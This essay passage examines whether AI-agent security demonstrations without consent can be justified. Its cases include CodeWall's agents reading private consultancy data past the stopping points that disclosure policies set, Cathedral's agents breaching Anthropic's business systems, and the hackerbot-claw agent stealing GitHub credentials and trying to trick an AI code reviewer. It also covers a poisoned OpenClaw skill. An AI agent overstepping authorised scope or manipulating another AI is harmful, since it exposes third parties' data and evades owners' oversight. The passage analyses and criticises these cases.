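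At the permissive end, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gives federal agencies a template in which they promise to treat research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. If McKinsey's policy resembles that template, Price is right that it authorised some testing. If it resembles NCC Group's, his argument fails even for the agent's first request. Explicit invitations to test seem to be rare among large companies. The website diostatus (2026) graded the policies of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, and found one that explicitly invited testing. It graded only 22 directly from the policy text, so the exact number is uncertain.

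Even a generous policy sets conditions, starting with which systems a tester may approach. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US foreign aid agency, lists three groups of web addresses and excludes everything else, including its suppliers' systems. Excluding suppliers reflects a limit on any owner's consent, since MCC has no right to let strangers attack another company's computers. A tester therefore has to know who owns a machine before testing it, and an AI agent that follows connections from one system to the next may not find out in time.

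Disclosure policies also set a point at which testers must stop, and CodeWall's own account suggests that its agent went past it. MCC requires testers to stop and report as soon as they discover exposed nonpublic data, and McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets the same rule for personal information. CodeWall recounts that the agent's written reasoning included "WOW!" when the first real employee identifier appeared, and "This is devastating" once it had seen the scale of the database. Under MCC's rule, the test should have ended when that identifier appeared. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the security issues once it had discovered them, so it apparently had some limit, but a later one than MCC's.

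A defender of CodeWall could fairly argue that counting messages reveals nobody's secrets, and that owners take a report more seriously when it shows how much is at risk. That argument does not extend to reading individual employees' search histories, which show what those people were working on.

Many policies also restrict automated tools. NCC Group bars automated vulnerability scanners because they may disrupt its services. AlixPartners, another consultancy, prohibits large automated scans and the removal of data. The people who wrote these rules for conventional scanners did not have to decide whether they cover AI agents. An agent that tries hundreds of addresses in a few minutes behaves much like a scanner, so the same rule should probably apply. An agent that sends a few carefully chosen requests is more like a human tester, but it might also test fifty other companies the same afternoon.

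Some owners also restrict the tester's purpose. IBM (2025) protects access that is "solely" for good-faith testing, and requires the tester to use the results "primarily" to improve security. McGraw Hill goes further and forbids any use of the findings except reporting them to the company. A tester who tells anyone else loses the company's protection. Under such a rule, CodeWall would have needed the owner's agreement to publish its article.

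IBM's rule is harder to apply to a vendor, because a test intended to attract customers is not solely a test. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the break-in as a calling card for CodeWall. But bounty hunters also work for money and reputation, and few people think this disqualifies them. A commercial motive becomes a problem when it changes what the tester does, such as choosing a target because it is famous or letting the agent run until the numbers are impressive.

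### BCG's terms and the later break-ins

After McKinsey, CodeWall's agents entered systems belonging to Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain, two rival consultancies. The dates are CodeWall's own.

| Consultancy | Agent gets in | CodeWall reports the flaw | Owner fixes it | CodeWall publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 28 February | 1 March | 2 March | 9 March |
| BCG | 12 March | 12 March | 14 March | 31 March |
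| Bain | 12 March | 17 March | 19 March | 13 April |

BCG's policy allows a closer check of Price's argument. In its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use*, as they stood in September 2026, BCG promises not to sue testers or report them to the police "for accessing our systems without authorization" if they comply with all the terms. The wording in March may have been different. This safe harbour is a conditional promise to overlook unauthorised access. It gives the tester valuable protection against BCG, but it is not the "explicit authorization" that Price claimed to have from McKinsey. BCG also cannot promise anything on behalf of a prosecutor or the people whose records the tester reads.

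Under BCG's policy, a tester must stop as soon as they identify a vulnerability, and the safe harbour does not cover third parties' data. Participants also declare that they have never accessed the personal data of BCG's customers or users, and have securely deleted any they acquired by accident. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes a database of 3.17 trillion rows, much of it licensed from outside suppliers. It included real people's employment histories. The agent also had access to the pay of BCG's senior partners and the names of 399 employees, matched to the client cases they worked on.

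Whether CodeWall kept to those terms depends partly on what the agent opened. The agent could have learned a good deal from the database's structure and row counts without reading anyone's record, but it is less clear how it could have established that the names were real without looking at some of them. It is also debatable whether data that a supplier has licensed to BCG still counts as a third party's data.

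The Bain case leaves less doubt that someone read private material. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, published by CodeWall, quotes questions that employees of Bain's clients typed into its chatbot, with the companies' names blacked out. The database held 9,989 such conversations. CodeWall's report came five days after the agent's first access. CodeWall says the agent mapped how a real attacker could move further into Bain's systems and keep access, "to determine scope and impact".

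Almost any further step would serve that purpose, because going deeper always reveals more about what an attacker could do. A tester measuring a flaw's full impact therefore has no obvious stopping point short of the whole network. BCG's rule is better in this respect because it requires the tester to stop once the flaw is known and leaves the owner to investigate the rest on its own system.

### Consent to an agent that proposes its own targets

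CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target because the firm had a public disclosure policy and had recently updated Lilli. It predicts that agents "autonomously selecting and attacking targets will become the new normal". Price, however, told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that had disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. For BCG, CodeWall writes that it agreed with the agent's assessment and "turned it loose". People chose the criteria and decided to go ahead, so the agent's part in the selection does not reduce their responsibility.

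Even if a published disclosure policy counts as consent, somebody with a list of companies that have policies still has to read each policy, check that the intended system is in scope and configure the agent to obey the conditions. Using an AI agent makes it easier to skip one of these steps. Kiledjian thinks a system that chooses whom to attack raises serious questions about control, authorisation and liability, even if it can choose only organisations with disclosure policies.

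An owner can consent to testing by people it has never met, as companies that run bug bounties do. It needs to know what testers will do much more than who they are. AI agents pose a difficulty because many policies rest on assumptions about human testers that nobody needed to write down. Few people had the skill to get into a well-defended system, and those who did worked slowly and would usually recognise that messages were private before reading many of them.

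At $20 an attempt, one person can afford to test hundreds of organisations. An owner that was content to hear from a dozen careful testers a year has not obviously agreed to testing by a thousand agents, and a policy that doesn't mention agents is weak evidence either way. If an owner knows about the McKinsey case and its policy still doesn't mention agents, testers have somewhat better reason to think it accepts them.

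Using disclosure policies to choose targets also creates a perverse incentive. Restricting an agent to organisations that have a policy is plainly better than letting it target anyone. But if publishing a policy attracts uninvited agents and embarrassing articles, a company's lawyers have a reason to tighten or remove it. Researchers who find flaws by accident would then lose the protection these policies mainly exist to provide.

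Price's other criterion, a high profile, benefited CodeWall more than the public. After publishing the McKinsey article, CodeWall gave the agent "response data and engagement analytics", apparently figures on how readers had reacted, and asked which organisations were likely to have the same problems. CodeWall had a security reason to ask, since McKinsey's competitors were building similar tools at about the same time. But if the figures did describe readers, the publicity from one break-in helped it choose the next target. Dittrich and colleagues object in *The Menlo Report* to choosing research subjects for convenience, and choosing them for publicity seems no better.

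### Whether later approval can repair missing consent

Much of Price's defence concerns what happened after the entry. CodeWall reported promptly, McKinsey cooperated, and both sides agreed on when to publish. If the policy did not authorise the test, could McKinsey's later conduct have done so?

An owner can drop a complaint. If a man borrows a neighbour's ladder without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, the matter is closed, but he still didn't ask. The law also recognises a stronger form of later approval, ratification, in which a person adopts an act that another person did in their name, as if they had authorised it from the start. Ratification fits these cases badly because CodeWall was acting for itself. BCG's terms also state that a report does not create an agency relationship between the tester and BCG.

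Later approval is also poor evidence of what the owner would have said beforehand. When CodeWall contacted McKinsey, it already knew how to enter McKinsey's database and was preparing to write about it. McKinsey had good reason to correct the draft whether or not it welcomed the test. Nothing suggests that CodeWall applied pressure, and Price describes McKinsey's team as amenable and professional, but CodeWall had created a situation that put McKinsey under pressure by entering the database first. BCG's behaviour is even harder to read as approval, because it gave feedback on several drafts over a week but declined to comment publicly.

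If approval after the event counted as consent, consent would depend too much on luck. Owners are likely to forgive a test that goes well and gives them a free report. McKinsey would hardly have approved if the same agent, with the same instructions, had corrupted Lilli's database, even though Price would have made the same decision on the same information. McKinsey can also waive only its own complaint, and the employees whose search histories the agent read had no part in editing the article.

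Price could have asked McKinsey before the test, in an email as short as his request for safe harbour, whether Lilli was in scope and whether an autonomous agent was welcome. That request may only have been a reasonable precaution, to get written confirmation of a protection he believed he already had. Advance notice would probably not have spoiled the demonstration, since McKinsey had failed to find the flaw for two years. If McKinsey had refused or never replied, CodeWall would have known that it did not have consent.

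### Bug bounties and the Cathedral dispute

XBOW showed that a vendor can prove an agent's abilities on live systems with the owners' permission. In 2025 its agent reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard by reporting flaws to companies that had invited such reports, and XBOW's staff reviewed the findings before submitting them. The companies set the scope in advance and judged whether the reports were valid. XBOW gained publicity and a sales argument from this, much as CodeWall did from McKinsey.

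Disputes can arise even with explicit permission, as a case from October 2026 shows. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents reached the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *The Washington Post*, they reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff discussions of advanced AI models. Anthropic says that they did not reach customers' conversations with its models, or the models themselves.

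Anthropic says Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to commercial tools that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix, which suggests that even an invited test can create a lot of work for the system's owner.

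Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to report everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He may well be right, but finding a significant problem would not show that they had kept to the rules.

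CodeWall and Cathedral both said they had kept access to a minimum, and in both cases the owner had to judge this largely from its own logs and the tester's account. A bounty at least gives both sides the same rules to refer to in a dispute. But it cannot authorize testing of systems that belong to someone else, so an agent that moves from the owner's software to a supplier's may also need the supplier's permission.

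## The view that public benefit can justify a demonstration without consent

Some owners refuse every test and ignore every report, which leaves the people who depend on their systems exposed. Those who think public benefit can replace consent begin their argument with these cases. Most of them accept that entering a system uninvited does the owner some harm, but they argue that preventing a much greater harm can justify it.

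In a well-known example from 1978, the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think that the hiker acts rightly but owes the owner for the furniture. The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1910, when it held that a crew was right to keep its ship tied to a dock during a storm but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock.

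### The argument in five steps

A demonstrator's argument has more steps than the hiker's, since other people still have to act:

1. A flaw or a capability seriously endangers people.
2. Those who could remove the danger will not act on private warnings.
3. A demonstration would make them act.
4. Nothing less intrusive would make them act.
5. The demonstration does little harm, and the tester repairs whatever harm it does.

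The argument needs all five claims, and the one that usually fails is that nothing less intrusive would work. Suppose an uninvited entry has a 90% chance of getting a hospital to repair its network, while showing the hospital's regulator a test on a replica has an 80% chance. The entry adds only ten percentage points, and that gain has to outweigh everything that counts against the intrusion, but testers tend to treat the full 90% as the benefit.

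The justification also depends on what the tester wants to prove. Testers no longer need a stranger's network to show that AI agents can break into organisations in general. Showing that a particular hospital is exposed does require some contact with its systems, but a dummy record would normally be enough.

### The Morris worm, the Carna census and the Jeep

Robert Morris's 1988 worm, which Spafford condemned, was meant to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate, according to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Morris tried to keep the worm from disrupting anyone's work. Before copying itself onto a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there, since several copies would slow the machine down. Morris feared that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he had it ignore one positive answer in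 seven. He underestimated how often copies would check the same computer, and so many accumulated that machines crashed.

According to the GAO (1989), Congress's audit office, the worm reportedly reached up to 6,000 of the just over 60,000 computers on the internet. Dealing with it cost sites, including military bases and medical research facilities, from $200 to more than $53,000 each. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. University experts did most of the repair work. The worm apparently caused no permanent damage, but the GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

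The worm did change some behaviour. Government agencies set up emergency response centres, and *Morris worm*, a retrospective written fifteen years later, describes it as "what might have been a wake-up call". But the GAO reported later break-ins through a known flaw. In one case the vendor had still not supplied a fix, and in another the site had not installed the available fix. Spafford pointed out that Morris could have reported the flaws instead. Morris also designed the worm to avoid notice and released it from MIT to hide its origin, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to warn.

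A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeal judges held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to cause any loss. Under that reading, a demonstrator who misjudges what a program will do is still responsible for the result.

The Carna botnet is a better case for the public-benefit view, because its operator kept control of it. In 2012 an anonymous researcher logged in to devices, many of them home routers, that had a factory password or none. The researcher installed a small program on about 420,000 of them, used them to survey the entire internet, and published nine terabytes of results in March 2013 as *Internet Census 2012*. By the researcher's account, the program ran at low priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and came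 with a file that explained the project and gave a contact address. No serious damage came to light, although few owners of home routers would have known how to check for it.

The survey did not need a botnet. In *An Internet Census Taken by an Illegal Botnet* (2014), Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann concluded that the census data was real but suffered from flawed methods and poor documentation. They noted that researchers had already done legitimate surveys of similar or greater size. Five months after the census appeared, a University of Michigan team released ZMap, a program that could scan the internet's main address space from a single machine in under 45 minutes.

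Carna's defenders can rightly reply that counting the devices with factory passwords required trying those passwords, but trying them on a random sample of a few thousand devices would have given a good estimate. Manufacturers and owners also failed to act on the warning. In 2016 criminals used the same weakness to build the Mirai botnet, which controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak and helped knock major websites offline.

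The 2015 Jeep demonstration is arguably the clearest example of one that worked. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, took remote control of Miller's Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *WIRED*, was driving it at 70 miles per hour near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to this without knowing exactly what the researchers would do, but the drivers around him had not consented. Miller and Valasek cut the transmission on a stretch of motorway with no hard shoulder, and the car slowed to a crawl with a large truck coming up behind.

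Miller and Valasek had been sharing their research with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for nearly nine months. Their private warnings led the company to release a fix five days before Greenberg's article appeared, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Three days after the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, so the publicity probably got the fix into far more cars.

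None of this required a road with other drivers on it. In 2013 Miller and Valasek had taken control of a Ford and a Toyota through a laptop plugged into the car, and the manufacturers had played the result down because it needed a physical connection. A wireless attack on a closed track would have answered that objection just as well. The two researchers carried out part of the 2015 demonstration in an empty car park, where they disabled the brakes and Greenberg rolled into a ditch. The fear in Greenberg's account of the motorway drive may have hurried the recall. If so, the demonstration was persuasive partly because it endangered bystanders, the people whose protection is supposed to justify it.

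### The Dutch tests of public interest, proportionality and subsidiarity

The Netherlands has made this argument part of its prosecution policy. In 2013 the Dutch prosecution service published guidance, updated in 2020, on people who break into a system to report a flaw. Prosecutors ask whether the person acted in a substantial public interest, did no more than was needed to show the flaw (proportionality), and could have achieved the same thing by a milder method (subsidiarity). The policy does not guarantee immunity, and the police may still investigate.

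Two Dutch cases show how much depends on what a tester does after getting in. In 2012 Henk Krol, a politician, used a login someone had given him to enter a medical laboratory's records. He opened and printed several patients' files and took the story to the media. A court accepted that exposing the weakness served the public, but fined him €750 because he had looked at more files than he needed and had given the laboratory too little time to respond. In 2020 the security researcher Victor Gevers guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account and tried to alert the people responsible. Twitter said it had seen no evidence of the login, but Dutch prosecutors concluded that he had got in. They did not charge him because they judged that he met the conditions for an ethical hacker.

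Gevers is a leading figure in the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation founded in 2019. Its members scan the internet without permission for machines with a known flaw, then email the owners. DIVD's code of conduct includes the same three tests. A scan of this kind places very little burden on each owner, and DIVD has no product to sell them.

DIVD's best-known case shows that private warnings can fail even when the company cooperates. In April 2021 it reported seven flaws to Kaseya, whose software lets IT firms manage their customers' computers. Kaseya had fixed several of them by July, when a ransomware gang exploited one that remained and hit up to 1,500 businesses. DIVD then used its scans to find exposed Kaseya servers and warn their operators. The number of servers online fell from over 2,200 to fewer than 140 within days, partly because Kaseya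 was also telling customers to switch them off.

Kaseya was already working on the fixes in May, so a public demonstration would have failed the subsidiarity test if DIVD had broken into a Kaseya customer to speed them up, as a defender of such demonstrations might say it should have. The break-in would also have told criminals where to look before customers could protect themselves, and quite possibly made the attack come sooner.

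### Good-faith rules in Belgium, the United States and Portugal

Belgium put a similar protection into law in February 2023. Anyone may look for vulnerabilities in a Belgian organisation's systems without its consent if they do not intend to defraud or harm, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. Since 2024, they must send a first report within 24 hours of the discovery and a full one within 72 hours. The Belgian parliament has in effect decided in advance that searching for flaws serves the public, so testers do not have to prove it case by case. However, they may publish their findings only with the centre's agreement, so a public body controls the publicity that a vendor usually wants most.

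In the United States the protection is weaker. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that class of systems or its users safer. IBM's disclosure policy has the same two qualifiers, "solely" and "primarily". The department's policy gives a defendant no rights in court and does not bind state prosecutors or prevent an owner from suing.

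Portugal published its reform in December 2025, and the decree was due to take effect on 3 April 2026, according to Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*. It exempts some acts that would otherwise be crimes, under strict conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* explains that testers must not seek economic advantage, breach data protection law, deceive people, alter data or disrupt a service. They must report their findings to the owner and the data protection regulator, keep them confidential from everyone else during the process, and delete the data within ten days of a fix. The ban on economic advantage would probably rule out a break-in like CodeWall's, even if it benefited the public.

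Other governments have proposed similar protections for researchers. Germany's justice ministry did so in November 2024. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who "meet certain safeguards".

All these rules protect people who find a flaw and report it. They offer little protection to someone who wants to impress an audience, because a proportionality test excludes the extra steps that make a break-in impressive. Someone who accepts the whole five-step argument would have to say either that the laws are too narrow or that they rightly require testers to leave persuasion to others.

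### When a judge authorises the entry

Governments sometimes enter strangers' computers for the public's benefit. In the United States, a judge's authorization takes the place of the owner's consent. In early 2021 hackers planted hidden access points on thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Many owners removed the access points after public warnings, but hundreds did not. In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter the remaining American servers, copy the access points as evidence and delete them. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaw or look for other malicious software, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used similar warrants to remove PlugX, spying software the department linked to the Chinese government, from 4,258 computers.

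These operations avoid most of the weak points in the five-step argument. The danger was already present on each machine, public warnings had failed there, and deleting the malicious program removed the danger without the need to persuade anyone. A judge with no stake in the result approved the plan before the FBI entered the machines. The procedure's own weakness is that the judge hears only from the government and the owner learns of the entry later.

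A live demonstration leaves the target as vulnerable as before until the owner acts, so the clean-ups are a poor precedent for breaking in to make a point. They do show that someone other than the owner can sometimes legitimately give permission. In the Exchange case, court approval took about five weeks from the first public warning.

### hackerbot-claw

Two cases from early 2026 show how the Dutch tests apply to AI agents, although Dutch prosecutors handled neither. In late February, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share their code. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on one of Anthropic's models and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous", so a person may have directed some of the work.

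The account targeted the automated systems that projects use to check and build new code. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, but gives inconsistent totals for how many attacks succeeded. Cohen confirms that the attacker ran code in three of the targets. From one very popular project, the account took a credential that allowed changes to the project's contents, and sent it to an outside server. It also tried to trick an AI code reviewer into approving a malicious change, but the reviewer refused.

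The worst damage was to Trivy, a free security scanner that thousands of organisations use. Sharma reports that someone used a stolen credential to make the project private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious add-on for a code editor. A message on the project's front page said that the credential was now revoked and added, "You're safe now". A warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), called the whole episode an attack campaign. GitHub removed the account, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

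The account has at least an arguable case that it served the public interest. The weaknesses were real, and a flaw in a widely used project endangers everyone who installs it. Datadog says the attempts confirmed the value of its existing defences and led it to strengthen them. The request for donations counts against the account but does not prove that the rest was a pretence.

The campaign fails the subsidiarity test. The faulty settings were in public files, so anyone could have read them, copied a project and tried the attack on the copy. Private reporting was also possible, since Sharma's company and another researcher both told the maintainers about the weak settings that way. Nothing in Sharma's detailed chronology suggests that the account tried private reporting first.

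The demonstration was also disproportionate. Running a harmless command would have shown that the flaw could be exploited, without sending a working credential to an outside server. Deleting a project's releases added no further proof, because the attacker had already used the flaw to get in.

The aftermath at Trivy was much worse. Aqua Security, which maintains the scanner, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, according to its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to publish malicious versions of Trivy that stole secrets from the people who ran them. The European Commission was one of the victims. *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, traces the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data to the malicious release. The data included names, email addresses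 and some messages, and related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

It is unclear how much of this to blame on whoever ran hackerbot-claw. Aqua Security attributes the March attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, and SANS, a security training organisation, credits the same group with the February attack on Trivy. Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026) reports that the group's leader told an interviewer the original access came from a partner he would not name. The "research agent" may have been a criminal's joke from the start, or a reckless experiment that criminals exploited. Either way, nobody could rely on the promise that Trivy was safe. The last step of the public-benefit argument requires the tester to repair the harm, but a stranger who has taken a credential cannot do that alone, because only the owner can find and replace everything the intruder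 might have reached.

### O'Reilly's add-on for OpenClaw

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, ran a far more careful demonstration in January 2026 involving OpenClaw, an AI assistant then called Clawdbot and briefly Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on a user's own computer and can read files, send messages and carry out commands. Users extend it with add-ons called skills from a public registry. O'Reilly suspected that users judged a skill's safety by how many times it had been downloaded.

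O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk, and used a flaw in the registry to push its download count above 4,000. Developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*. *The #1 Most Downloaded AI Skill Was Malware*, from the small security site HackerNoobTips, reports that 16 people installed it within eight hours, and that the skill contacted O'Reilly's server to prove it had run but stole nothing. Users saw a message telling them that they had been hacked "harmlessly", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

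The targets who had not consented included the registry, whose counter O'Reilly manipulated, and the developers who installed the skill. The developers had agreed to run a stranger's add-on, but not to take part in an experiment, and O'Reilly had deceived them about the add-on's popularity.

The public-interest case for the demonstration was strong because OpenClaw had become hugely popular within weeks, and a malicious skill could have read a user's private messages or taken over other accounts. Criminals did exploit the registry, where HackerNoobTips counts 1,184 poisoned packages. That count supports O'Reilly's warning, but it also suggests that the warning was not enough to keep criminals out.

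O'Reilly also does fairly well on proportionality. He took no data, told people what had happened and stopped quickly. But he could have done less. The downloads alone showed that a fake count attracted real users, and he could have shown what a skill can do by running it on his own machine. Running code on strangers' computers added some proof that people would use the skill after downloading it, but it also left each of those strangers with the uncertainty that Spafford described.

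The defence is weakest on subsidiarity, largely because of O'Reilly's own account. He told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, "immediately engaged" with his reports and started making fixes. If so, it is hard to argue that a private report about the counter would have failed. O'Reilly also contributed fixes himself. In public, though, Steinberger complained about the abuse he received for giving away an unfinished hobby project, and about researchers who demanded bounties.

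O'Reilly can answer that Steinberger was only part of his audience. Users were trusting download counts, and other companies were building similar registries, so a quiet repair would have taught them nothing. This is a reasonable point, but it supports publishing the finding more than testing it on unsuspecting people. He could have recruited volunteers for a study of how people choose add-ons and told them afterwards which one was fake. That would have taken longer, while the number of users was growing every day. The demonstration probably narrowly fails a strict subsidiarity test, but it did far less harm than hackerbot-claw's campaign.

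### Who decides that a demonstration is necessary

In all of these cases except the court-approved clean-ups, the people who wanted to run the demonstration also decided that it was necessary. They estimated the danger, judged whether the owner would respond to a warning, and predicted how much harm the demonstration would do. People who have spent months on a discovery tend to judge that the danger is large and that the owner will be slow to respond. Morris knew more about his worm than anyone else did, but he wrongly believed that it would hardly slow anyone down.

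The Dutch, Belgian and American rules deal with this bias mainly by threatening to punish testers who judge wrongly. The threat makes a careful tester more cautious, but any punishment comes too late to protect the owner. Whether a tester is punished also depends partly on luck, as does whether an owner later approves of the test.

Defenders of the public-benefit view can reasonably reply that reviewers with no stake in the result should judge whether a test is necessary before it runs. One of the reviewers could speak for the users. They could ask to see the warnings that the owner ignored, the results of a trial on a copy, a written stopping point for the agent, and money set aside for the clean-up. Having to produce these things would expose weak cases. In the hackerbot-claw case, there were no ignored warnings to show, and O'Reilly would have had to explain why volunteers would not have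 been enough.

Review works only if the reviewers' remit covers the experiment and they have the power to refuse it. The Minnesota board did not treat the Linux experiment as research on human subjects, and the Zurich commission could only advise. A private panel also cannot make an illegal entry lawful. Before Portugal's reform, the law firm ECIJA asked in *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* whether legislators were ready to make exceptions to the principle that a judge must authorise interference with private data and communications. The same question arises whenever experts approve a break-in that exposes other people's records.

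A public authority could lawfully permit a demonstration without the owner's consent, but it would seldom need to. If a regulator is convinced that a hospital's network endangers patients, it can usually order the hospital to repair the network or submit to a test. The EU requires its most important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. These tests provide realistic evidence, and the firm knows who is responsible for them.

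Prior review would therefore remove much of the bias, but it would also prevent most of the demonstrations. The remaining cases would mainly involve owners no regulator can reach, such as a company abroad or the hundreds of thousands of people who do not know their router still has its factory password. Breaking into those routers to publish a count would do little for their owners. A reviewer would have a better reason to approve an operation that repaired the routers, as the FBI did with the infected computers.

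## The view that some capabilities should not be demonstrated at all

Some people think certain capabilities are too dangerous to demonstrate anywhere, even on one's own computer or with the owner's consent, because a demonstration can teach others to carry out the attack. Their main comparison is with gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier spread. The scientists at the centre of the dispute over that research worked lawfully in their own laboratories, but critics objected to them making the pathogens at all and to them wanting to publish their methods.

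### The H5N1 experiments and the US response

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 about 60% of the people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily between humans, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. That September the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had produced a strain that spread between ferrets, which virologists generally regard as the best animal model for human flu. Doherty and Thomas (2012) recall in *Dangerous for ferrets* that his experiment was the main topic of conversation at the meeting. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

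Supporters of the experiments said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a strain might escape, or that someone might use the papers as instructions for a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, at first recommended publishing the main findings without the detailed methods, as Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research*. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board approved full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Following the original advice would have required a system for giving the missing details only to people who needed them, which a World Health Organization meeting that February had concluded would be difficult to set up quickly.

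Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments from January 2012 until early 2013. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, and that October the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new framework required expert review before the government funded such work.

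A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order from President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

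The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the ban the first explicit prohibition. It still depends on judgement, because a footnote directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society.

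Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 have not resumed, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

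### How many deaths to expect from a year of research

During the 2014 pause, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, had tried to estimate the risk by multiplying the chance of an accident by its likely consequences. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) starts from American records of four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The table shows the calculation without rounding the intermediate steps.

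| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths if the pandemic happens | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
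| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 1,700 | about 1.9 million |

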